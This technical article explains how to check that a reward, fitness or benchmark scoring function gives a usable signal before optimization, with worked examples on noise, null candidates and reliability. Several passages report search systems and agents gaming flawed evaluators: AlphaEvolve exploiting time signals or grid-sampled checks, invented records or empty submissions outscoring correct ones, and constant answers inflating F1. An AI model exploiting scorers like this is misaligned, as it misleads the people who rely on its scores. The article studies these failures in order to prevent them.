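# Checking that a reward or fitness function gives a usable signal before optimizing against it

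## What a search needs from its evaluator

A score-guided search proposes candidates, such as programs, prompts, model answers or robot controllers, and an evaluator scores each one. The search keeps or reinforces the higher-scoring candidates, uses them to propose new ones, and repeats the cycle, often many thousands of times. Evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, automatic prompt optimization and newer systems in which a language model writes and rewrites code all work this way. Different fields call the evaluator a reward function, a fitness function, a verifier or a benchmark. Because the search selects candidates by score, it can improve them only in ways that change their scores. Before starting the search, a designer can learn a good deal about which differences between candidates the score reflects.

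Suppose a programmer wants software that corrects misspelt words. The program has five versions, A to E, each one edit away from the next, and the evaluator counts how many of 100 misspelt words each version corrects.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12 | 20 | 35 | 51 | 64 |

A search that starts at B tries the two neighbours, A and C, and keeps C because 35 is higher than 20. It then moves to D and then to E, where it stops because no neighbour of E scores higher.

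AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), runs this loop on a much larger scale. A language model rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, normally written by the user, runs each new program and returns a number.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model where evolution would keep a candidate. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's "advantage":

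advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If the five spelling programs were five answers to one prompt, the mean would be 36.4, the standard deviation 19.2, and the advantages −1.27, −0.85, −0.07, 0.76 and 1.44. The advantages depend only on differences between scores, so adding a thousand points to every score would not change them.

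### The landscape and its gradient

The biologist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 as a picture of evolution. Each location stands for a combination of genes, and the height of the ground stands for fitness. Wright wanted to know how a species could get from a lower peak to a higher one when selection pushes only uphill. Stadler's *Fitness Landscapes* formally defines a landscape as a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates are near or accessible from which, and a function that assigns each candidate a number. In the spelling example, the candidates are the five versions, the rule is that one edit makes a step, and the function counts corrected words.

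The definition is also used outside biology. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (Ye, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same triple to the settings of software systems. Hill climbing found better settings than random sampling on one system, BATIK, but lost that advantage on another, H2, where performance varies more erratically between neighbouring settings.

People tend to forget the rule about steps because it concerns the search rather than the evaluator. In a 1995 Santa Fe Institute paper, Terry Jones called this "one operator, one landscape". Changing how the search makes new candidates changes the landscape, even if every score stays the same. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. A search can add and remove single edges, or it can have a language model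 edit a short program that draws the graph. Both searches can count edges in the same way. But many elegant graphs have short programs, and many of the ugly graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have none, so the program search may avoid them.

A usable gradient here means score differences among reachable candidates that exceed noise and tend to favour higher target quality, which is whatever the designer wants more of and uses the score as a proxy for. In calculus a gradient is a derivative, and Stadler notes that theorists analyse continuous landscapes with derivatives but treat finite ones as graphs. Versions B and C of a program are connected by a step and differ by 15 points, but there is no derivative between them. Reinforcement learning does compute a derivative, but with respect to the model's parameters, so the evaluator itself can be a yes-or-no test.

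The word "reachable" matters in that definition. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model (a trained evaluator of a language model's answers) can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give the search a nearly flat objective, if it gives almost equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. It also proves that the same reward model can produce a flat objective for one language model and a steep one for another. So nobody can certify an evaluator independently of the search that will use it.

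Stadler would reserve the term "landscape" for cases where a candidate's score depends only on the candidate and stays roughly constant over time. When candidates compete against one another, a candidate's score also depends on its current rivals, so a check made at the start may no longer hold later in the search.

### Five ways a signal fails

Suppose the five spelling programs stay the same, with E still the best and A the worst, and only the evaluator changes. In the first case, the test words are so badly misspelled that none of the programs corrects any of them.

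| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, very hard words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The signal is flat, so a search starting at B has no basis for choosing C over A. In GRPO the standard deviation is zero, which leaves the advantage formula undefined, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* explains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training on 190 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset that a small model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, and what remained of each update came mostly from a penalty term that holds the model close to its starting point.

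Even if every attempt in a sample gets the same score, the reward may still vary across attempts outside the sample. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates how often every attempt fails on a task the model can sometimes solve. With a pass rate of 10%, sixteen attempts all fail about 18.5% of the time. With a pass rate of 20%, this happens 2.8% of the time, and with 30%, 0.33%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts through five training runs with eight attempts per prompt, and found that their signal was sparse and intermittent. On average, these prompts contributed to 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts, but every hard prompt contributed in at least one run.

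Very easy test words cause the opposite trouble.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, very easy words | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This evaluator is saturated. E is a far better program than A, but the scores are already at their maximum and can't reflect the difference. *EP-GRPO* (2026) treats uniform failure and uniform success as the same breakdown, which is arithmetically correct because the score differences are zero in both cases. But uniform failure requires easier tests or partial credit, while uniform success requires harder tests. The designer can tell which case applies from the average score. Saturation can also begin partway through a search that started well, as the candidates improve.

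Suppose the evaluator now gives one point to any program that repairs at least 60 of the original 100 words, and zero to the rest.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 60 or more words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score identifies the right program but doesn't indicate where a search at B should look for it. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) constructs an extreme case of this. Twenty genes each specified whether a connection in a small neural network was present, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations conferred any benefit. Evolution alone never solved the problem. Even if an individual had received the right combination by luck, mating with almost any other individual would probably have broken it up.

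Hinton and Nowlan then let some genes leave their connections undecided, as switches that the organism set at random, repeatedly, during its life. For example, an organism with fifteen genes right and five undecided has a 1-in-32 chance of hitting the good network on each try, so being nearly right now improved fitness. Fitness rose gradually toward what had been an isolated peak, and the search followed that rise.

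Most designers get the same effect by rewriting the score. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, report that FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, worked best with "rich" scores that quantify improvement. Their example is MAX-SAT, where the goal is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, and the number of satisfied clauses gives partial credit. They considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope at the time because it was unclear how to supply a rich enough score. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, they scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the ones that touched. This gave higher scores to arrangements that were closer to touching, and the search went faster and further.

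A few scores of zero cannot show whether the fitness landscape is flat or has an isolated peak. Showing that a peak exists requires using the same evaluator to score a candidate already known to be good.

Noise is a different kind of failure, because the scores do differ. For example, a language model that rates each program's output from 0 to 100 might give the same output different ratings on different readings.

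| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 48 | 55 | 41 | 52 | 50 |
| Second rating | 53 | 44 | 52 | 47 | 54 |

B scores highest on the first reading and E on the second, so a search that keeps the top score is keeping the luckiest candidate. In GRPO, noise can do more than slow the search down. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 49.9, 50.0 and 50.1 give exactly the same advantages as scores of 10, 50 and 90. If the small differences are noise, training still makes a full-sized update, but in an arbitrary direction.

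Noise also distorts measurements of a landscape's ruggedness. Huang, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, added random error to artificial landscapes and measured the correlation between neighbouring scores. It fell from 0.115 without noise to 0.087 at the highest noise level they list, making the landscapes look more rugged than they were. Most of that drop appeared at the lowest noise level. The landscapes were rugged to begin with, so this is weak evidence about smooth ones.

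Finally, the evaluator could run each program on ordinary text, where most words are already correct, and report the percentage of words that are correct afterwards.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, ordinary text | 95 | 93 | 90 | 88 | 97 |

Version A changes very little, so it does little harm. The middle versions fix more misspellings but also spoil correct words, and only E fixes enough to outweigh the damage. A search that starts at B, three steps from E, improves its score by moving to A, four steps from E, and stops there. Researchers call such a signal deceptive because following it leads away from the goal, even though the best candidate has the highest score, the scores differ, and they may be perfectly repeatable.

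Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, measured how much a misleading score can harm a search. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, scoring each network by how close the robot ended up to the goal. In a maze with long dead ends that led toward the goal, selecting by this score produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs, while random selection did so in 4. Novelty search, which ignored the goal and rewarded ending up somewhere new, succeeded in 39.

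Whether the distance score works depends on the maze. In an easier maze, search using the same score succeeded in all 40 runs, while random selection succeeded in 21. Rewarding novelty doesn't work in every maze either. When Lehman and Stanley opened two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could wander out into empty space, novelty search solved it in 5 of 100 runs and search using the distance score solved it in 2.

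### What to ask before the search starts

These failures come down to three questions about the candidates a search will actually produce:

1. Do their scores differ?
2. Do the scores differ by more than noise?
3. Do the differences favour the target quality?

Flat and saturated evaluators fail the first requirement, that candidates get different scores. So does an evaluator with an isolated peak, for any search that starts far from that peak. The requirements are in logical order, because the direction of a difference doesn't matter if rescoring would make the difference disappear. They also run roughly from least to most effort to check. A few dozen scores will usually show whether candidates differ at all, but judging direction takes some knowledge of quality that doesn't come from the evaluator.

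An evaluator needs checking before the search starts, because a rising score does not show that the target quality is rising too. Selection pushes the score up in either case. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve applied to a packing problem and notes that nothing in the loop depends specifically on geometry. The harness returns a number and the loop increases it, so the mathematician still has to make sure the number reflects the intended mathematics.

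*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports what happens when a score doesn't reliably measure what the researchers want. They wanted a formula that ranks singularities, the points where a geometric shape is not smooth, as a procedure works to remove them. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve produced formulas that exploited signals of elapsed time, such as a count of objects the procedure had created so far. Some apparently perfect scores came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues saw the same "cheating phenomenon". For instance, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by sampling it at a grid of points, a function that dips below zero between those points can still pass. In all these cases the curve of scores would have looked like success, and only a held-out measure, a separate test of quality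 that the search never optimizes, could have shown otherwise.

The best score can rise during a search even when the scores differ only by noise. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 50 points and scoring adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten scores will average about 58 and the best of a thousand about 66, so the best score will keep rising, on average, as the search continues.

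The last reason to check first is that a check takes far fewer evaluations than a failed search. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, each unsuccessful run lasted 250,000 evaluations, so the 37 failed runs with the distance score used more than nine million. Scoring twenty varied candidates ten times each takes 200. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model for each result. A failed run is also hard to interpret. On FunSearch's hardest problem, finding a record-sized set of points in eight dimensions with no three in a line, 4 of 140 experiments succeeded. The evaluator was sound, but someone who ran the search only once would most likely have seen it fail and might have blamed the score.

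Checking a reward or fitness function beforehand cannot guarantee that the search will succeed. Lehman and Stanley point out that in general nobody can know how an algorithm will do on a problem without running it. Some searches are also so cheap that running one is the sensible first check. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small language model. At that price, testing in advance whether the scores move saves little, but the designer still needs another way to check that the scores measure what was intended.

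## Scoring candidates whose quality is already known

The check that takes the least work requires no search. The designer scores a few candidates of known quality and sees whether the evaluator ranks them correctly. Some are null candidates, which certainly lack the target quality, such as an empty answer, a constant, a random choice, or the unchanged input. At least one is a reference candidate, which is certainly good, such as an expert's solution. Others are copies of the reference with known amounts of damage, so that their quality falls in between.

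For the spelling programs, the null candidates could be a program that outputs nothing and one that returns its input unchanged. The reference could be a text corrected by hand, and the damaged copies could be the same text with some of the corrections removed. The table gives their scores on three evaluators: the count of corrected words out of 100, the pass mark of 60 corrected words, and the percentage of correct words in ordinary text. In the ordinary text, 95% of the words are assumed to be correct already.

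| Candidate | Words corrected | 60 or more | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged input | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Reference, half the corrections removed | 50 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Reference, a fifth removed | 80 | 1 | 99 |
| Reference | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The word count rises as it should. With the pass mark, the reference scores 1, so a peak exists, but a copy of the reference with only half of the corrections scores the same as an empty output.

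The ordinary-text scores also rise in the right order, but the unchanged input gets 95, which is higher than three of the five programs (B, C and D got 93, 90 and 88). Testing only the empty output would not have revealed this problem, so it helps to try several kinds of null candidate.

### An empty migration that beat the agent

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn the comparison into an admission rule. A metric f can serve as a headline score, or as the target of an optimization loop, only if

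f(null) + ε ≤ f(reference), with ε > 0

The margin ε has to be larger than the evaluator's noise, or a lucky rescoring could reverse the result.

They learned the rule from their own mistake. They had built an agent that translates database code from Oracle's dialect into that of PostgreSQL, another database system. An empty migration, which translates nothing, scored better than the agent on every headline metric they had published until then.

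One of those metrics was behavioural fidelity, which compares the behaviour of the translated code with that of the original in Oracle. A common formula for the similarity of two sequences doubles the number of matching items and divides by the total number of items in both. Two empty sequences give zero divided by zero, which software usually sets to 1.0 because the sequences are identical. Grynets and colleagues found that their metric also gave two empty sequences 1.0, and that 11 of the first 20 units of code they had selected printed nothing in Oracle. An empty migration matches Oracle perfectly on those 11, so it averages at least 0.55 over the 20. A real translation that prints one stray message for one of those 11 units scores lower on it.

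Another metric counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the tables and other objects mentioned in its body exist, so wrapping a statement in a function is enough to get it accepted. About 78% of the "ok" verdicts were therefore uninformative. PostgreSQL accepted the human-written translations 6.15 percentage points more often than the agent's, but among verdicts where it had checked the references, the gap was 0.45 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

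Optimizing for acceptance would have rewarded hiding statements inside functions. This had already begun by accident, and it accounted for the difference between two real versions of the agent's prompt. The null candidates should therefore include the easiest trick the designer can think of, as well as the empty answer.

The reference can also fail, which is just as informative. On a clean database, only 35.93% of the human-written translations loaded on their own, 40.26% loaded once the objects they depended on were in place, and 49.50% loaded under at least one of these conditions. For about half the units, a failure by the agent might therefore have come from the test setup. In a separate incident, a network outage caused the evaluator to record 109 units as failed translations. If a known-good candidate scores zero, the designer should look for a fault in the evaluator before concluding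 that the candidates are bad.

### What a constant answer earns

Sometimes the null score follows from the formula of the metric, with no need to run anything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, work this out for R-Judge, a benchmark in which a language model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe):

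F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a fraction π of the records are unsafe and a model answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. A fraction π of its labels are right, so its precision is π. Substituting these gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690. Five of the 21 language models that gave valid answers in Wang and colleagues' tests scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The score for always answering "unsafe" also depends heavily on the share of unsafe records. It would be 0.18 if 10% were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were.

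A model that answers "unsafe" at random, a fraction p of the time, has precision π and recall p, so its F1 is 2πp / (π + p), which increases with p. On R-Judge, a fair coin scores 0.513, and a search could raise that to 0.690 just by making the model answer "unsafe" more often, without the model learning anything about safety.

Balanced accuracy removes this slope. It averages the share of unsafe records labelled unsafe and the share of safe records labelled safe. The constant answer gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and the random answer gets (p + 1 − p) / 2, which is also 0.5 for any p and any mix of safe and unsafe records.

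Results for two of the models show how much the choice of metric matters. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of the safe records and scored an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 4% of them and labeled almost every record unsafe, yet its published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70 too. Balanced accuracy separates the two models, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Metrics without a simple formula are also at risk. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues reported that a program giving the same answer to every question could get high win rates on popular chat benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

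The R-Judge case also exposes a weakness in the admission rule, because the result depends on the choice of reference. A perfect judge would have an F1 of 1.0, well above 0.690, so F1 passes the rule if the reference is perfect. So does the fidelity score for database migrations, because a perfect translation would beat 0.55. Both metrics fail when the reference is a real system that someone might want to improve. It makes sense to test against both kinds of reference. A perfect reference shows whether the evaluator can reward quality at all. A candidate from the search's starting point shows whether the search could raise scores by making candidates more like the null candidate.

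### Damaging the reference

A scorer can easily rank a correct answer above an empty one, because an empty answer usually looks wrong. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule, under which the correct submission must outscore every worse one by more than ε, including worse ones that look right. They tested this on their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the cleaned records with a short report on its work. They ran three ready-made submissions through the benchmark's official scorer and compared each with the true records.

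| Submission | Official score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| No records, tidy report | 0.648 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records, tidy report | 0.987 | 0 |
| The correct records, tidy report | 0.987 | 1 |

The empty submission scored below the correct one, so a check with only those two would have passed. The invented records revealed the fault. The scorer's "correctness" component compared the number of submitted records with the number stated in the agent's own report, without checking whether the records were real.

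On a smaller task with 25 records, Zhang and colleagues kept the correct records but attached a report that contradicted them. The score fell by 0.398, from 0.980 to about 0.58. An empty submission with a tidy report scored 0.645 on the same task, so a search using this scorer would have favored it over the correct records with a contradictory report.

When the evaluator awards partial credit, damaging a correct submission in measured steps gives more information. Take F1 against the true records, where precision is the share of submitted records that are real and recall is the share of real records submitted. Deleting half the records from a correct submission leaves precision at 1 and lowers recall to 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667. Replacing half of them with invented records lowers precision, recall and F1 to 0.5. The score falls in both cases, as it should, but omitting records lowers it less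 than inventing them. Whether omissions should be penalized less depends on what the records are for, and the designer can decide that before a search starts trading one kind of error for the other.

An all-or-nothing evaluator gives no such curve, so the test is whether one small fault takes the score from 1 to 0, as it should. In the τ-bench benchmark, an agent handles simulated customer requests, in a shop for instance, and looks up or changes database entries. Zhang and colleagues fed recorded passing runs back through the official reward function. An intact run scored 1.0. The score fell to 0.0 when they altered one database entry the agent had written but kept its format, and also when they put in a wrong answer of the right form. The reward function compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so it gives no credit for errors that look plausible.

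The null candidate, an agent that takes no action, passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks because their correct outcome involves no change to the database and no required answer. The scorer isn't exactly wrong about these tasks, but it can't distinguish an agent that rightly left the database alone from one that never started. The average null score is only 0.043, but the score on those five tasks is 1.0, so a system trained on them would receive full reward for doing nothing. Null candidates therefore need to be scored on each task separately.

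KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor programs, also has a few tasks like this. On three of its 250 problems, the correct output is zero or so close to zero that a program returning only zeros can pass. One of them reduces each row of numbers to its maximum and then subtracts the mean of that single number, which always gives zero. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, dropped all three problems before running their experiments.

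Harmless changes to the format of a reference answer should not lower its score, because otherwise the search will optimize formatting. Zhang and colleagues tested the scorer for GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short factual answers, on five types of answer. In all five, it passed correct answers, including those with different spacing, capitals or unit signs, and failed invented ones. They also ran 2,000 ready-made submissions through the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model writes the right call to a piece of software, and every one passed or failed as it should have.

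The fault in ComtradeBench may be uncommon. Zhang and colleagues examined the scorers of nine benchmarks, and only ComtradeBench's graded appearance alone. But they ran test submissions on only four of the nine and relied on reading the code for the other five. One of those five, ToolBench, uses a language model as its judge and has no correct answer to compare with, so nobody could build the correct submission this check needs.

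A known improvement can test a scoring function just as a damaged copy can, with the older version as the worse candidate. Grynets and colleagues taught their migration agent how Oracle behaves when a query finds no suitable row. Two translations that had silently returned an empty value now raised an error, as Oracle does. Although this made them more faithful, the number of accepted translations fell because the evaluator treated any error as a failure.

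### Setting the zero and the ceiling

Known candidates also make raw scores readable. In one competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, entrants pick out the words in a tweet that carry its sentiment. A score of 0.66 out of 1 sounds like a decent start. But handing back every tweet unchanged scores 0.593, and the threshold for a gold medal was 0.727, so 0.66 is halfway from doing nothing to gold. The general formula is

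normalized score = (score − null score) / (ceiling − null score)

It also works for measures where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction change sign together.

Tam and colleagues used this formula, multiplied by 100, to compare ways of managing an AI agent's memory while it repeatedly rewrote its solutions to ten Kaggle competitions. They found each null score from theory or by grading a do-nothing entry. Four of the ten show how different the scales are:

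| Competition | Do-nothing entry | Do-nothing score | Gold | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | Tweet unchanged | 0.593 | 0.727 | 1 |
| Chatbot preferences (lower is better) | Class frequencies | 1.096 | 0.984 | 0 |
| Cleaning scanned documents (lower is better) | Average pixel value | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Tabular data, May 2022 | Random ranking | 0.5 | 0.998 | 1 |

Tam and colleagues set 100 as the score for a gold medal, not for a perfect result, because the gap between the two varies so much across competitions. If doing nothing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 100, a gold-medal entry would score only 10 in the chatbot competition, where entrants predict which of two answers a person will prefer, but 99.7 in the tabular competition. The drawback is that gold is only the best that people had done, so entries can score above 100, which Tam and colleagues allowed.

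Headroom is the gap between the starting score and the best score attainable in the search space. If the five spelling programs are the whole space, a search that starts at B has a headroom of 44 points, from 20 to 64, even though the scale goes up to 100. In most real searches, nobody knows the best attainable score in advance. The score of a reference candidate that the search could produce is a lower bound on it, and a perfect score is an upper bound.

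The assumed upper bound can be far too high. One ComtradeBench task required agents to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens (short pieces of text) each, but allowed them only 6,000 or 12,000 tokens of output, depending on the model. That was enough for about 111 or 222 records, so even an agent that made no mistakes could not have achieved an F1 above roughly 0.26 or 0.46. Zhang and colleagues calculated this limit and left the task out of their main results.

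Small headroom leaves less improvement for a search to find. In the experiments by Tam and colleagues, the weakest of three language models averaged 70.5 with the plainest memory system, and the best memory system added 5.6 points. The strongest model averaged 93.2 with the plainest system, and the best added 1.5. The models may differ in other ways that matter, so headroom may not be the whole reason, but a designer who tested memory systems only on the strongest model would have seen a much smaller gain.

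Normalizing can also turn an apparent partial success into a failure. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to label on a budget far too small for a language model to read each one. When an agent left an item unanswered, the researchers filled in an uninformative fallback: an empty string for extracting a product's attributes, a random label for judging whether a product matched a shopper's search, and a confidence of 0.5 for detecting AI-written text. For each task, they set zero at the score of a submission made up entirely of fallbacks and the ceiling at the score of the true labels.

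GPT 5.6 Sol scored 0.198 on matching products to searches and 0.500 on detecting AI text. The fallback score on the second task is exactly 0.500, and the reported averages imply that it is about 0.198 on the first. The model's average gain over the three tasks was 0.061, and practically all of it came from extracting attributes, where the model scored 0.184 and the fallback score is 0.

How useful the zero is depends on the null candidate that sets it. In about 37% of the attribute-extraction items, the product listing doesn't state the attribute, and the correct response is a special "no value" answer. An agent that always gave that answer would be right about 37% of the time, whereas the empty string is never right. Whether the "no value" agent would also get a higher F1 depends on how the metric counts correct abstentions, which is easy to check by scoring it. When several null candidates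 are available, the safest zero is the score of the best one.

### What lies between the ends

An evaluator that passes these tests separates candidates at the two ends of its scale. A search usually has to choose among candidates between those ends, which may be close together.

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared simple baselines with published methods on 36 prediction tasks. The tasks came from studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each introduced a new deep-learning method. For each task, they defined a trivial predictor, which returns a constant or follows a fixed rule, and then had a language model write a reasonable baseline in a single attempt, without pretrained models or GPUs. The median baseline covered 95.5% of the distance from the trivial predictor to the published method, and on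 12 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. On six tasks, it covered less than half the distance. When a simple baseline covers almost all the distance, the null and reference candidates may be far apart, but a search for better methods has to work with the last few percent. Designers can check whether this is true of their task by adding a simple baseline to the known candidates.

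Even an evaluator that grades every known candidate correctly may give the same score to all the candidates being compared. Zhang and colleagues replaced the faulty ComtradeBench scorer with F1 against the true records, which gives 0 to invented data and 1 to correct data. They then compared seven language models on one task, and all seven scored 1.000. The software around the models retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results, so the submitted files were identical for every model.

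When the models had to do that work themselves, the same scorer gave 1.000 to four of them, 0.400 to GPT-4o and 0.000 to the other two. The four models that still tied had averages ranging from 0.92 to 0.97 on a wider set of five tasks.

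## Measuring noise and the differences it hides

A designer can check whether a difference between two scores is more than noise by scoring the same candidate more than once. The variation between those repeated scores is the noise floor, and differences smaller than that are too unreliable to guide a search.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) includes some of these repeats almost by accident. In a few runs, the automatic prompt optimizer being tested returned its starting prompt, so the same prompt was tested twice. On 42 instruction-following questions, one outcome changed from right to wrong. On 30 competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 4 the first time and 3 the second. That is a difference of 3.3 percentage points, as much as GPT-4.1 Mini's score changed on the same problems when it switched to an optimized prompt. Both models ran at temperature 0, which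 people often expect to give identical answers because the model always picks the most likely next token.

Language model judges are inconsistent too. Grynets and colleagues had a judge rate the same items again at temperature 0, and it changed 16.2% of its verdicts.

Each source of noise needs its own kind of repetition:

| Source of noise | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Score the candidate on a fresh sample of items |
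| Randomness in a model's answers | Generate new answers to the same items |
| The judge | Rate the same answers again |
| Training | Train again with a new random seed |
| Timing, when speed counts | Run the same program again under the same load |

Repeating an evaluation measures only the noise from whatever changes between runs. The spelling evaluator, for example, always gives program C 35 out of 100 on the same 100 words, so rescoring shows no noise, but a different 100 words would give a different score. For a pass-or-fail test with n items and a pass rate of p, the standard error from the choice of items is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.8 points for program C.

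### From repeated scores to reliability

Whether a noise floor is high or low depends on how much the candidates differ. Reliability puts the two together:

reliability = 1 − noise variance / observed variance

It is 1 when all the observed spread is real and 0 when all of it is noise. To estimate it, score k candidates m times each. Take the variance of each candidate's m scores and average these over the candidates, which gives the noise variance of a single score, N. Then average each candidate's scores and take the variance of those k averages, V. Averaging m scores divides the noise variance by m, so

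reliability of the averages = 1 − (N/m) / V

For a single score, the real variance is T = V − N/m, and the reliability is T / (T + N).

For example, the language-model judge rated the five spelling programs 48, 55, 41, 52 and 50 on one reading and 53, 44, 52, 47 and 54 on the next. The average variance within a program is 30.8, so noise should contribute 30.8 / 2 = 15.4 to the variance of the programs' averages. Those averages are 50.5, 49.5, 46.5, 49.5 and 52, and their variance is only 4.05. The formula therefore gives a negative reliability, which can happen by chance in a small sample. A designer should treat it as zero.

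The word count is far more reliable. The observed variance of 12, 20, 35, 51 and 64 is 460. If each program were tested on its own random sample of 100 words, the choice of words would contribute about 19 of that, so the reliability is 1 − 19/460, or 0.96.

That figure holds only for those five programs. Later in the search, the candidates might all fix around 64% of the words, with real differences that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The real variance would then be 4 and the noise variance 23, so reliability would be 4/27, or 0.15, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. Bringing reliability back to 0.5 would take about six times as many words.

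For a fixed number of evaluations, scoring many candidates a few times each usually gives a better estimate than scoring a few candidates many times. With 200 evaluations, scoring 20 candidates ten times each gives a standard error of about 10% on the noise variance and about 32% on the variance between candidates. Scoring 100 candidates twice each gives about 14% on both.

### How many items a difference needs

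Suppose a designer wants to detect a 3-point difference between two candidates that each pass about half of the test items. By the usual convention, the test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference and detect a real one 80% of the time. Those two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If each candidate gets its own random items, the number of items per candidate is

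n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, that is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,400 items per candidate.

Giving both candidates the same items reduces the number, because items that both pass or both fail then cancel out. What matters is c, the share of items that exactly one of the two candidates passes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − d²) / d²

| Share of items with different outcomes | Items needed for a 3-point difference |
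|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated candidates) | 4,350 |
| 35% | 3,040 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 10% | 860 |

Mitra and Mahmud measured this share between original and optimized prompts. It ranged from about 10% on general-knowledge questions, counting only subjects in which the prompt had changed, to 35% on deciding whether courtroom statements are hearsay. In that range, pairing reduces the number of items needed by 30% to 80%. It only requires keeping the result for each item, which many evaluation programs discard after computing the average.

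Real tests are often much smaller. Most of Mitra and Mahmud's had between 30 and 66 items. On a privacy task, GPT-4o-mini gained 10.5 points because seven items changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. If a changed item were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 34% of the time. For GPT-4.1 Mini on the instruction-following questions, twelve items changed to right and two to wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 1.3% of the time. Only two of the study's nine comparisons, including this one, fall below 5% on this test.

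The same applies to graded scores. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) used a language-model judge to score four AI research agents on 40 open-ended scientific tasks. Their averages ran from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100, and paired tests found no significant difference between any two agents. The published confidence interval for the gap between the top and bottom agents implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so 40 tasks would detect a real gap 80% of the time only if it were at least about 3 points. Each agent ran only once per task, so we can't tell how much of that standard error comes from random variation between runs, the only part that more runs would reduce, and how much comes from agents being better at different tasks.

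### The luck of the best

These calculations apply to two candidates chosen in advance. A search picks the highest scorer out of many, and luck has usually raised that candidate's score. Among 100 equally good candidates with normally distributed noise, the best score averages 2.5 standard errors above the true value. Near 50% on a 200-item test, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the winner appears to be about 9 points better than it is. An agent that keeps resubmitting an unchanged method can raise its best score in the same way.

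Pairing also reduces the effect of luck here. If all 100 candidates are scored on the same items and any two of them get different results on 20% of those items, luck's contribution to the winner's lead over the group falls to about 5.6 points.

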